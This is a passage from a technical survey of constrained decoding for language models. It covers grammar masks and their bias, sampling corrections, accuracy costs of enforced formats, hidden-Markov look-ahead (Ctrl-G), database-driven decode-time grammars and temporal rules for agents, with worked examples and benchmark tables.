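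Their own method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to repeatedly revise a valid text, starting from a masked sample. Each step keeps the current text up to some point, generates a new ending under the mask, and accepts or rejects the result at random. The chance of acceptance depends on how likely each of the two texts is under the unmasked model and how likely the masked procedure is to propose it. The unknown total probability of all valid texts cancels out of this calculation.

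The simplest variant, Restart, regenerates the whole text at each step. In the five-bit example, it always accepts a move from 00000 to a string that starts with 1, but accepts the reverse move only one time in 16. The share of 00000 falls from 50% to 27% after one step and reaches the correct 5.9% within ten.

Researchers often measure the remaining error as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average log-ratio between two distributions that is zero when they agree. In the five-bit example, the KL divergence from the correct distribution to the masked one is 0.47. After ten steps on three benchmark tasks, Restart's KL divergence was about five times lower than masking's and nearly nine times lower than ASAp's. Those ten steps require eleven complete generations for one answer.

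The team also tested whether better samples help find more software bugs. They gave 100 generated inputs per method to a fuzzer, a program that mutates inputs and feeds them to the software under test, and counted how many branches of the code it reached in an hour. For SQLite, coverage was 28.3% with masked inputs, 29.9% with ASAp and 33.7% with the best Markov chain variant. That variant rewrites text from places where the model is uncertain, but another variant came closer to the correct distribution. At least for fuzzing, variety around a good input seems to matter as well as fidelity to that distribution.

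Sequential Monte Carlo works on several partial texts at once. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) applies it to language models and compares the computation required to that of beam search, the standard method of keeping several candidate texts. At every step, the program multiplies each candidate's weight by the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens before rescaling, so a candidate loses weight when the mask removes tokens the model was likely to choose. From time to time, the program drops low-weight candidates and copies high-weight ones.

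Suppose that of ten five-bit candidates, five are 00000 and five start with 1. Each 00000 candidate ends with weight 1/16, because the mask removed half the probability four times, and each of the others keeps weight 1. The weighted share of 00000 is then (5/16) / (5 + 5/16) = 1/17.

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, separated the value of correcting the mask's bias from the value of additional checks on meaning. With ten candidates and Llama 3.1 8B, they obtained these scores (accuracy for the first two tasks, a drug-likeness index for the third):

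| Task | Mask only | Mask + weights | Full method with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.559 | 0.597 | 0.620 |
| Goals for a planning program | 0.086 | 0.083 | 0.419 |
| Molecules | 0.189 | 0.228 | 0.577 |

The weights alone gained about four points on two tasks and nothing on the third. Most of the improvement on planning and molecules came from combining resampling with checks that no grammar could express, such as simulating a plan to see whether it reaches the proposed goal. The checks rarely added more than 30 milliseconds per token, which Loula and colleagues describe as minimal. But 30 milliseconds is about five times what Llama 3.1 8B needed to generate a whole token in XGrammar's tests, though those tests used a newer graphics card. The program also has to generate ten texts instead of one.

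### A correction from the parser

Özgü and colleagues avoid repeated sampling with SHIM, a small model trained once per grammar to estimate $h$. They draw 1,000 unmasked texts from the language model and run each through the grammar's parser. For every token, they record the parser's state, how far the text has got into the current word, the token, and whether the finished text was valid. They then train a logistic regression or a small neural network to predict validity from the first three. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of its estimate to the score of each allowed token. The output remains valid because the mask still applies.

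They tested Mistral 7B on 14 grammars for logical formulas over bit strings, with these average results:

| Method | KL divergence | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking (SynCode) | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, up to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |

The logistic regression cut the divergence by more than three quarters and was slightly faster than masking, probably because it avoided some long detours that masking forces. In the same study, Markov chain sampling took 2.4 to 20 times as long as SHIM per valid text. On SQL, SHIM took under five seconds, while ASAp once took 84 minutes for a single sample. SHIM did better than masking on three of four database queries and worse on the fourth, the only one that joined two tables.

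These gains are in fidelity; the tests did not measure whether the answers were correct more often. SHIM also needs valid examples to learn from. If the model satisfies a grammar as rarely as in the SQLite case, 1,000 unconstrained samples would include only about four valid ones. The correction is therefore likely to be weakest where the mask changes the model's choices most.

### Faster decoding and training under the mask

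Many servers combine masks with speculative decoding, here with a small model rather than the grammar proposing the tokens. Without a mask, the rule for accepting these proposals guarantees the same distribution as the large model alone. Nie and colleagues prove that adding a mask gives the same distribution as ordinary masking, so the output has the same bias.

They measured the bias as total variation, the share of probability that must be moved to make two distributions equal. It is 0.44 in the five-bit example. For Qwen3-8B it was between 0.17 and 0.68 on JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, and 0.996 on balanced brackets. The correction that needs the least computation looks one token ahead and adds less than half a millisecond per position. It reduced total variation from 0.418 to 0.359 on brackets with a toy model, but increased it from 0.575 to 0.622 on one JSON format.

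The bracket result also raises doubt about whether a model's "own distribution" over valid strings is the right target. Qwen3-8B wrote a valid bracket string about once in ten million attempts, so this distribution describes extremely rare outputs, and reproducing it faithfully won't necessarily give better answers.

Another approach is to train the model to prefer texts that the grammar allows. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari et al., 2026) does this with reinforcement learning and without labelled answers. For each input, the model samples three answers under the mask and generates one by beam search. A frozen copy of the original model scores each answer on how probable it is given the input and on how well the input could be reconstructed from it. The second score penalises bland answers that would fit almost any input. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers in each group more likely.

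After GrammarRL training, the model needs only one decoding pass, taking the most likely allowed token at each step. Its scores were on average 9.8 points higher than those of the untrained model decoded the same way, across Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three tasks: translation into sign-language glosses, classification of scientific abstracts, and extraction of names. With the 1-billion-parameter model, GrammarRL beat or roughly equalled sampling methods that generated ten times as much text on glosses and names, but lost to them on abstracts. On names, plain beam search with the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.857, against 0.787 for GrammarRL. Each new grammar requires retraining, which rules the method out for agents whose tools change with every request.

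### The cost in correct answers

Verma measured the effect of JSON on accuracy directly, using 200 school mathematics problems and five random seeds. Each model answered in free text, then with a request for JSON in the prompt, and finally with a mask that enforced it:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
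| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

The request alone improved accuracy for two models and lowered it by 3.4 points for the third. Enforcement with the mask then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen, 4.4 on gpt-oss (a noisy result) and 25.3 on Llama. Verma concludes that the mask is the main cause of lost accuracy and that the size of the loss depends on the model.

Such measurements are easy to get wrong. In Verma's first run, Qwen appeared to solve only 27% of the problems in free text, because its thinking mode was on and the length limit cut off its reasoning before the answer. The first well-known result was disputed on similar grounds. Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that format restrictions reduce reasoning accuracy, and Kurt replied that the prompts and answer parsing were to blame, as *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) recounts.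 Later evidence has not settled the matter. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites one measurement that found losses of up to 8.7 points under strict schemas, and a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, reach the opposite conclusion from Verma. They tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles in four formats. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. On these averages, asking for the format accounts for most of the loss.

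The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Verma tested mathematics in JSON, and Lee and colleagues' detailed results also show that masking substantially reduces accuracy for that combination. Averaged over their six models, accuracy fell by 6.6 points without a mask and 11.0 with one. SmolLM3-3B lost 12 points without the mask and 23 with it, while for two other models the mask made almost no difference. A single figure for the accuracy lost to masking is therefore of little use for choosing a model.

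Training seems to explain part of the variation. Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when asked to answer in a particular format. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on mathematics when a mask enforced XML. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and skipped the calculation. This did not happen with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training on structured output covered mainly JSON.

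Structured formats probably reduce accuracy by shortening the model's written reasoning. Of about 110,000 paired answers, 71% were shorter in the structured version, and correct answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most. A language model does much of its computation by writing intermediate steps, so a format that discourages those steps removes one way of solving the problem. Lee and colleagues' formats included a reasoning field before the answer, but this did not prevent the loss of accuracy.

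The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely first and constrain only the final part of its output. Lee and colleagues tried this in two ways. In one, the model answered in free text and a second call converted the answer to the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, but used roughly twice as many tokens. In the other, the model used its thinking mode before writing the structured answer, which improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and worsened it in 11. XGrammar-2's tag-triggered switching allows free reasoning and constrained output within a single answer.

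Constraints do not always reduce accuracy. In Loula and colleagues' tests, adding a grammar improved accuracy on all three tasks that used one. On database queries, where an ill-formed answer is useless, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 55.9%. Lee and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to formats that only govern how an answer is presented, and exclude function calls.

If a grammar has no branch for refusal, the model cannot refuse. Adding one restores the option, but the model may still not use it. Verma found that Mistral 7B called a function more than half the time when none of those offered suited the request.

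## Ctrl-G: looking ahead with a hidden Markov model

Ctrl-G estimates the survival probability, which ordinary masking ignores, with a much simpler model than the language model itself. For this simpler model, one short calculation covers all continuations. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, describe three steps:

1. Sample texts from the language model and train a hidden Markov model to imitate them.
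2. Write the constraint as a finite automaton that accepts exactly the valid texts.
3. During generation, multiply each token's probability by the small model's estimate that the constraint will still be met, then rescale.

If $p(v \mid x)$ is the language model's probability for token $v$ after the text $x$, and $r(xv)$ is the small model's estimate once $v$ has been added, the third step gives $v$ the new probability

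$$p'(v \mid x) = \frac{p(v \mid x)\, r(xv)}{\sum_w p(w \mid x)\, r(xw)}.$$

The training happens once per language model. A new constraint needs a new automaton but no new training.

### A model with hidden states

A hidden Markov model produces text by moving among a fixed number of states. In each state it draws one token from that state's probabilities, then moves at random to the next state. The states are called hidden because only the tokens appear in the text. Three tables define the model: the probabilities of starting in each state, of moving from each state to the next, and of drawing each token in each state. Future tokens depend on past tokens only through the current state, which keeps the calculation short.

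Take a model with two states, "street" and "weather", and three tokens. It starts in either state with probability 50%. After each token it stays where it is with probability 80% and switches with probability 20%. The token probabilities are:

| Hidden state | car | cold | snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| street | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| weather | 10% | 40% | 50% |

### The backward calculation by hand

Suppose the word "snow" must appear within three tokens. The automaton has two states, "not yet" and "seen". It moves to "seen" at the first "snow" and stays there. It accepts a text if it is in the "seen" state when the text ends.

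The calculation starts at the end of the text and works backward. With no tokens left, the chance of success is 1 in "seen" and 0 in "not yet". It stays 1 in "seen" however many tokens are left, so we only need to calculate it for "not yet". Let $g_k$ be the chance that "snow" appears in the next $k$ tokens, given the hidden state that produced the most recent token.

With one token left, the model must be in "weather" for the next token and write "snow" there:

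$$g_1(\text{street}) = 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1, \qquad g_1(\text{weather}) = 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4.$$

With two left, a move to "weather" succeeds at once with probability 0.5, or fails and then succeeds on the last token with probability 0.5 × 0.4. That makes 0.7 in total. A move to "street" leaves only the last token, with a chance of 0.1:

$$g_2(\text{street}) = 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.22,$$
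$$g_2(\text{weather}) = 0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.58.$$

For any automaton, with $\delta(s,v)$ for the state it enters from $s$ on reading token $v$, the rule is

$$g_k(z,s) = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z) \sum_v P(v \mid z')\; g_{k-1}(z', \delta(s,v)).$$

Ctrl-G fills this table before it generates anything. It then needs only the probability of each hidden state given the text so far. If the first token is "car", the state was "street" with probability 90%, so the estimate is 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 0.58 = 0.256. If it is "cold", the state was "weather" with probability 80%, and the estimate is 0.508. Suppose the language model itself prefers "car":

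| First token | Language model | Estimate | Product | Ctrl-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 50% | 0.256 | 0.128 | 30% |
| cold | 40% | 0.508 | 0.203 | 47% |
| snow | 10% | 1 | 0.100 | 23% |

A mask would leave the first column unchanged, because all three tokens can still lead to a valid text. If the first two tokens are "car" and "cold", the estimate is 0 for every next token except "snow", so Ctrl-G must write "snow".

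### What is exact and what is a guess

The zeros come from the automaton, so they hold even if the small model imitates the large one badly. The values 0.256 and 0.508 are estimates of what the language model would go on to write. A poor estimate affects the choice between "car" and "cold", and so how natural the sentence sounds, but "snow" still appears.

Zhang and colleagues show the difference with a sentence that must end with "in the park". Guidance, a library that only masks, added the phrase to an unrelated fragment. Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

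The calculation also accounts for the number of tokens left, so the length limit can't cut a text off before it is valid, as it can under a grammar mask. This part of the guarantee doesn't need a hidden Markov model. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) built a plain mask that forbids any token after which no valid ending would fit in the remaining length. In a test on JSON function calls with a limit of 128 tokens, the mask raised the share of valid outputs from 95.4% to 100%.

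### The cost of looking ahead

Generating a text with Ctrl-G takes on the order of $n \cdot m \cdot h^2$ operations, where $n$ is the length in tokens, $h$ the number of hidden states and $m$ the size of the automaton. The number of hidden states is squared because any hidden state can follow any other. Zhang and colleagues measure the automaton's size in edges, the arrows between its states, and one edge can represent thousands of tokens that lead from one state to the same next state.

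At $h = 4096$, $h^2$ is 16.8 million. The "snow" automaton has three edges, so a text of 32 tokens takes about 1.6 billion operations. With an automaton of 900 edges, roughly the size used in one of Zhang and colleagues' timing tests, the same text takes 483 billion. Their main experiments use 32,768 hidden states, which makes either figure 64 times larger.

Dang and colleagues timed a newer implementation with Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 card, 16 requests at a time. Their hidden Markov models use structured tables whose cost grows more slowly than $h^2$:

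| Method | Milliseconds per token | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.69 | 1.00× |
| Ordinary mask | 1.83 | 1.08× |
| Mask that counts remaining tokens | 1.86 | 1.10× |
| Look-ahead, 1,024 hidden states | 5.26 | 3.11× |
| Look-ahead, 4,096 hidden states | 8.23 | 4.87× |
| Look-ahead, 16,384 hidden states | 17.30 | 10.2× |

Preparation is cheap by comparison: about two GPU hours to sample two million texts and at most three more to train the small model.

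The extra time did little to improve accuracy on these tasks. With sequential Monte Carlo and 16 candidates per answer, correct function calls rose from 69.7% under the ordinary mask to 71.5% with 1,024 hidden states and 71.6% with 16,384. On database queries with eight candidates, the mask that counts remaining tokens scored 69.0% and look-ahead scored 69.1%. With a single candidate, look-ahead scored 56.2%, below the ordinary mask's 59.8%. The counting mask therefore looks like the better choice for tool calls and queries.

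### The 2024 experiments

Ctrl-G's first tests were on prose, where a mask does more harm. In the CommonGen benchmark, GPT-2 large had to write a sentence that used three to five given words. Ctrl-G and GeLaTo, an earlier system from the same line of research that handled only keywords, both did this every time. Ctrl-G's sentences were closer to human-written ones, scoring 31.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, against 29.0 for GeLaTo. FUDGE, which steers with a trained classifier, used all the words only 47% of the time.

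A larger experiment set Ctrl-G against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 800 story passages. The systems had to continue a passage or fill a gap in it, in most cases with given phrases, within a word count, or both. Ctrl-G combined the 7-billion-parameter model TULU2 with a hidden Markov model of about 2 billion parameters, trained on five million samples. Each system wrote 128 candidates per passage and kept the most probable. Three annotators, who did not know the constraints, rated each result from 1 to 5:

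| Task and system | Quality | Constraint met | Met, with quality above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation, GPT-4 | 4.40 | 57% | 56% |
| Continuation, Ctrl-G | 4.08 | 100% | 92% |
| Insertion, GPT-4 | 3.44 | 36% | 24% |
| Insertion, Ctrl-G | 3.67 | 100% | 79% |

For insertions, TULU2 did not receive the text after the gap. That text was part of the constraint, and only the hidden Markov model steered the output towards it.

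Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on reasoning. In 293 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, TULU2's working left out a number from the question. Forcing the working to include all the numbers raised accuracy on those problems by 3.4 percentage points, to 28.3%.

Models newer than GPT-4 still miss such constraints when given only a prompt. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna met 61% of 500 rules about which words may appear where and how often.

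### Improving and shrinking the small model

A hidden Markov model retains very little information about the preceding text. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced "coach" with "employee" in a sentence about a firing, and the model's predictions hardly changed. The hidden state is the only link between past and future, so a model with 4,096 states can carry at most log₂ 4096 = 12 bits about the text so far.

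Their method, LTLA, uses those bits better. A small added layer turns the language model's internal representation of the text into probabilities for the hidden states. The other tables stay fixed, so the backward calculation still runs only once. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by 10–15% overall and by 60% for the next token. On CommonGen, LTLA scored 32.1 on BLEU against 29.0 for a standard hidden Markov model, though Ctrl-G had already reached 31.5 with a large one. In a separate test on avoiding toxic text with GPT-2, LTLA added 14% to decoding time.

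Memory is also a problem for Ctrl-G. The hidden Markov model in *Norm-Q* (Gao and Yang, 2025) has 4,096 hidden states, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 223 million parameters. Copying and moving data took more than 95% of the running time of Ctrl-G's symbolic part. The usual remedy is to store each number in fewer bits, but standard 8-bit rounding cut the share of texts that met their constraint from 100% to 21%.

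Most of the probabilities are tiny, so rounding turns them into zeros. If a whole row becomes zero, that hidden state can no longer produce any token, and valid continuations disappear along with invalid ones. Deleting the smallest 85% of the values did no harm, but deleting 86% reduced the success rate to zero. Norm-Q adds a tiny amount to every value after rounding, then rescales each row to sum to one. This kept the success rate at 99% with 8 bits and 96.8% with 3 bits, and shrank the tables by more than 99%.

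Even without compression, success in these tests was only 97.6% with 8,192 hidden states and 96.5% with 16,384. The mathematical guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, and a program that relies on it should still check the finished text.

### Why several rules multiply

An automaton that enforces two rules at once must track progress on both, so each of its states is a pair. For "contains snow" and "contains car" it has four states: neither word seen, only the first, only the second, or both. Each further required word doubles the number, so twenty words give about a million states. With 4,096 hidden states and 32 tokens, the backward table would then hold 137 billion entries, or 550 gigabytes at four bytes each. Bans on single words add almost nothing, because a violation ends the text and leaves no progress to track. But long policies contain many conditions that must hold before some later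 step, and the automaton has to track each of them.

Some single rules need just as many states. For example, a rule might require the twentieth token from the end to come from a given list. A deterministic automaton reads from left to right and can't detect in advance where the text will end, so its state must record which of the last twenty tokens were on the list. That takes about a million states. A nondeterministic automaton can follow several branches at once, so it can open a new branch at each listed token and count nineteen more tokens, which takes only about twenty states. For the SQL grammar that Dang and colleagues used, the nondeterministic automaton had about 32,000 states, and building the deterministic one exhausted the computer's memory.

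The difficulty is that several branches may accept the same text, and a simple backward sum would count that text several times. Sun and Meel's system, NFA-LM, estimates the sum from random samples of valid endings and assigns each ending to a single branch. They compared it with two other methods on their 500 rules, using the small model Gemma 4 E2B, 128 hidden states and a limit of 256 seconds:

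| Method | Rules met | Average seconds | Quality (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 100% | 2.5 | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 43% | 155.6 | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | 100% | 28.5 | 2.48 |

A language model graded quality only for texts that met their rule, so Ctrl-G's score covers only the cases it could finish. In one text, XGrammar's mask let the model repeat "end" dozens of times before writing the required word.

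NFA-LM has a proven error bound, but at these settings it is too loose to be informative about whole texts. It limits the total variation from exact look-ahead to 0.1 times the length in tokens, which is 6.4 for 64 tokens, but total variation can never exceed 1. The measured errors were far smaller, with individual estimates off by at most 0.3% in the 232 cases where an exact calculation finished in time.

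Nested formats cause a similar explosion, since a finite automaton needs a separate state for every possible stack. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) avoids this for deterministic grammars with a method called PASTA-G. Because open brackets must be closed one at a time, starting with the innermost, PASTA-G calculates the chance of closing one bracket within each possible number of tokens and combines these chances for the whole stack. The computation time then grows polynomially with length instead of exponentially.

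However, the table must record the hidden state both before and after each bracket closes. With 4,096 hidden states and 128 tokens, it needs 2.1 billion entries for a single kind of bracket. Scribner and colleagues checked the method on bracket strings and two-state hidden Markov models. They have not yet handled language-model tokens that don't line up with the grammar's symbols.

### Meta-Ctrl and robot plans

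A robot's plan must be both well-formed text and physically possible. For example, the robot has to open the dishwasher before it can put a plate inside. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a single automaton for both requirements would need 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory for a typical household task.

Meta-Ctrl keeps two automata. One checks the tokens, and the other reads each completed action as a single symbol. Every action has only one permitted spelling, so the program can combine the two calculations exactly. The sizes of the two automata add instead of multiplying, which leaves 57,000 states and 1.6 gigabytes.

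On the VirtualHome benchmark of household tasks, Meta-Ctrl raised the success rate of Llama 3 8B from 21.3% to 90.4%. On a second benchmark, Watch-And-Help, it raised the number of successful tasks from 0 to 47 out of 100. In tests with a real robot arm, the model produced 60 valid plans in 60 attempts with Meta-Ctrl and 3 without it. The arm completed 51 of the 60 plans produced with Meta-Ctrl.

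Most of the gain on VirtualHome came from the rules about actions:

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B alone | 21.3% |
| Mask for well-formed text only | 1.4% |
| Both automata, search without a language model | 83.8% |
| Both automata, mask | 81.7% |
| Both automata, untrained look-ahead | 90.7% |
| Both automata, trained look-ahead | 90.4% |

With only the text mask, the model wrote the shortest well-formed plan, which usually ran without errors and achieved nothing. Look-ahead added about nine points to the full mask, but training the small model to imitate the large one did not help here. Some required actions, such as plugging in a device, never occurred in about 100 million sampled tokens, so a small model that imitates the large one faithfully assigns very low probability to plans that need them.

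The guarantee covers only the encoded rules, applied to the robot's estimate of the room. On another benchmark, BEHAVIOR, the encoded rules about what each object can do rejected 17% of the reference plans. When no plan satisfies the rules, Meta-Ctrl enforces only the text format.

Splitting the automaton also removes only part of the growth. The automaton for actions has a state for each combination of the facts it tracks, so each additional yes/no fact can double its size, and thirty independent facts would give over a billion states. A check that runs when the model proposes an action can look up the current values of those thirty facts, but it cannot steer the model towards a valid plan in advance.

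## Decode-Time Grammars and Agent-C: constraints that depend on current facts

A grammar written in advance can require a cancellation to include a six-character booking number, but it can't list the bookings a customer may cancel today, because that list depends on the airline's database and the current time. A program with access to both can look up the list while the model is writing and use it to build the next token masks.

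Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call the result a decode-time grammar in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind Ctrl-G.) They developed the method for code, where models often refer to things that don't exist. When they asked a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for a matrix multiplication in TileLang, a language for GPU programs, it passed in a variable called `ictensor_q_newQ` that it had never declared. An ordinary grammar accepts this because it allows any identifier in that position. Larger models also make such mistakes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 236 billion parameters, kept writing `T.Buffer`, from a neighbouring dialect, instead of TileLang's `T.Tensor`.

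### Filling a slot from the database

The method treats the output as a series of holes, each with an expected kind of content, such as "booking". For each hole, the program picks a grammar fragment, a small grammar for that stretch of text. A fragment can contain slots with database queries attached. When generation reaches the hole, the program runs the queries, replaces each slot with its list of results, and compiles the fragment into masks.

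Suppose the airline's customer has four bookings. Apart from partly flown trips, the airline cancels any business booking, and any economy booking made within the past 24 hours. (Insurance and flights that the airline itself cancelled add further cases, which don't apply here.)

| Booking | Cabin | Booked | Already flown | Cancellable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H4T2KQ | business | 3 weeks ago | outbound leg | no |
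| H9M3RW | business | 3 weeks ago | nothing | yes |
| P7C5DL | economy | 5 hours ago | nothing | yes |
| P2X8VN | economy | 3 weeks ago | nothing | no |

The query returns two numbers, so the slot becomes `"H9M3RW" | "P7C5DL"` and the model cannot write the number of the half-flown trip. If every character is one token, the mask allows `H` or `P` first, and only `9` after `H`.

The customer has asked to cancel H4T2KQ, and the model gives that code a high probability and writes `H`. The mask then forces the remaining characters of H9M3RW, so the agent cancels a trip the customer wanted to keep. The call satisfies every rule in the grammar. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can still choose the wrong legal candidate, and in this case the mask causes the wrong choice.

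A narrower query would return only cancellable bookings that the customer has agreed to cancel. Here it would return nothing, so the program detects that no valid booking number exists before the model starts writing one. By default, the method then falls back to a looser fragment that accepts any identifier, which removes the guarantee. This default is reasonable for a draft program with incomplete declarations, but here it would admit H4T2KQ again. An airline should treat the empty list as a denial and leave the model the option of transferring the customer to a human.

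### Keeping later text consistent with earlier text

In code, many of the relevant facts come from the model's own output. When the model fills a hole that declares a variable, the program records the name before moving to the next hole. Later text can then use only names that earlier text introduced. When a block of code ends, the program removes the block's local names from the record.

One hole can have several fragments of increasing strictness. They might accept any identifier, any declared name, any declared name of the right type, or one particular name. Zhang and colleagues arrange them in a refinement order. A fragment $G_1$ refines $G_2$ if both describe the same construct and, for every set of current facts $\Gamma$,

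$$L(G_1[\Gamma]) \subseteq L(G_2[\Gamma]),$$

where $L(G[\Gamma])$ is the set of texts that $G$ accepts once the program has filled its slots from $\Gamma$. If the second fragment in the list excludes undeclared names, so do the two stricter ones, and the program can switch between these three from hole to hole without losing the guarantee.

Compiling all the fragments in advance is impossible. With $n$ possible names there are $2^n$ possible sets of declared names, and programming languages put no practical limit on $n$. Any finite collection of stored lists would have to use one list for two different sets, and it would be wrong for at least one of them.

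The guarantee holds only if every place that refers to something is a slot, the queries return only things that exist, the masking engine is exact, and the program's record of declarations matches the text.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with simpler remedies on 60 database questions, using the 0.6-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Correct results | Queries with invented columns | Tokens per answer |
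|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar that accepts any column name | 0% | 60 | 20.8 |
| No mask | 70.0% | 11 | 22.9 |
| No mask, up to four retries | 90.0% | 5 | 40.0 |
| No mask, valid columns listed in the prompt | 93.3% | 4 | 17.2 |
| Slot with the table's columns | 100% | 0 | 6.6 |

Their comparisons across languages and tools mostly use the kind of grammar in the table's first row as the baseline, which makes the gain look like a jump from 0% to 100%. That baseline performs worse than using no mask. Compared with a good prompt, the slot got four more of the 60 questions right and used fewer than half the tokens. The full system generated 10.6% to 17.8% fewer tokens per second than XGrammar.

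### Updating a mask in mid-answer

Facts can also change after the model has started to fill a hole. Suppose it has written the `P` of P7C5DL when another of the customer's bookings, P5K1ZB, becomes cancellable. The simple solution is to build a new parser from the new grammar and run it over the whole text again. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* presents a faster method, GramDelta, for engines built on an Earley parser.

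GramDelta keeps all the parser's partial matches and an index of the positions where each kind of element could begin. When the new rule arrives, GramDelta looks up every position where a booking number could begin, starts the rule there, and advances it over the `P` already in the text. It then adds only the matches that result. The next mask allows both `5` and `7`.

The correctness condition is that the result must be identical to a full rebuild. If $E$ is the set of partial matches for the text $x$ under the grammar $G$, and $\Delta G$ is the set of new rules, the updated set must be

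$$E' = \text{Earley}(G \cup \Delta G,\ x),$$

and the mask must be the one that $E'$ implies. The proof relies on the fact that a new rule never invalidates an old match, so $E \subseteq E'$. Every new match can therefore be traced to a rule that starts where the parser was already waiting.

That reasoning fails for deletions, which GramDelta doesn't support. It can add a booking that becomes cancellable, but the engine has to rebuild when a booking stops being cancellable, and that is the change that matters for safety.

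In a test with Qwen3-8B, an existing text of about 8,000 tokens and 32 updates, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Time per update | Added time per token |
|---|---|---|
| GramDelta | 3.8 ms | 7.8% |
| Same parser, full rebuild | 42 ms | 46.9% |
| llguidance | 49 ms | 37.8% |
| XGrammar | 501 ms | 536% |

GramDelta's advantage depends on how much of the earlier parse a new rule affects. When a rule affected the whole parse, GramDelta was only 1.8 times as fast as a rebuild. With few or no updates, XGrammar and llguidance added less time per token than GramDelta. A rebuild takes 42 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a booking that changes status once in a conversation.

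### Type checkers and the cost of a missing option

Some facts have to be worked out from the program so far because they are not in any database. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) found that 94% of the compilation errors in generated TypeScript were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that expects a string. Only 6% were syntax errors.

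In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` needs a string. Ending the argument there would be grammatical but a type error. To decide whether the unfinished expression can still become a string, the engine searches a graph in which types are the nodes and operations are the edges. The edge `.toString` leads from "number" to a function that returns a string, and calling that function leads to "string". The mask therefore allows `.toString()` and forbids a comma or a closing bracket. The engine rejects some valid programs because it covers only part of TypeScript and skips very complex types to make sure the search ends.

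Across six models, the method reduced compilation errors by 75% on one benchmark and 52% on another. However, Mündler and colleagues applied it only to programs that had failed to compile without it and kept the rest unchanged, to simulate an engine that covers the whole language.

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) applied the same decoder to every program and got the opposite result. Unconstrained generation produced significantly more correct programs in 22 of 24 settings. Qwen2.5 32B, for instance, solved 82.3% of one benchmark's problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

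Much of the loss comes from parts of TypeScript that the type checker doesn't support. Of 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints, the checker rejected 982, or 23%. One called a helper function, `isPalindrome`, that the model defined further down, which TypeScript permits but the checker does not. Under the constraint, the model wrote `is` and then completed it as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers, much as the airline's mask turned one booking number into another. In other cases the model repeated itself until it hit the time or token limit.

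Biagiola and colleagues then tested a checker that covered all of TOML, a configuration format. It raised the number of correct answers by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. When they removed features from the checker, correct answers fell by as much as 97%. A constraint that wrongly excludes valid options can therefore do more harm than no constraint. For code, the two studies together suggest generating without the constraint first, compiling the result, and turning the constraint on only for a second attempt.

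### Agent-C: a logic solver inside generation

Many of an airline's rules concern what happened earlier in the conversation. For example, the agent must identify the customer before it opens a booking. Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, introduced, has a small language for such rules. Its most useful construct, `Before`, means that whenever the agent calls tool $P$ under condition $\phi_1$, it must already have called tool $P'$ in a way that satisfies $\phi_2$:

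$$\forall t:\ (T_t = P \wedge \phi_1) \Rightarrow \exists t' < t:\ (T_{t'} = P' \wedge \phi_2),$$

where $T_t$ is the tool called at step $t$. The conditions can refer to arguments, to earlier results, and to current data such as a booking's owner.

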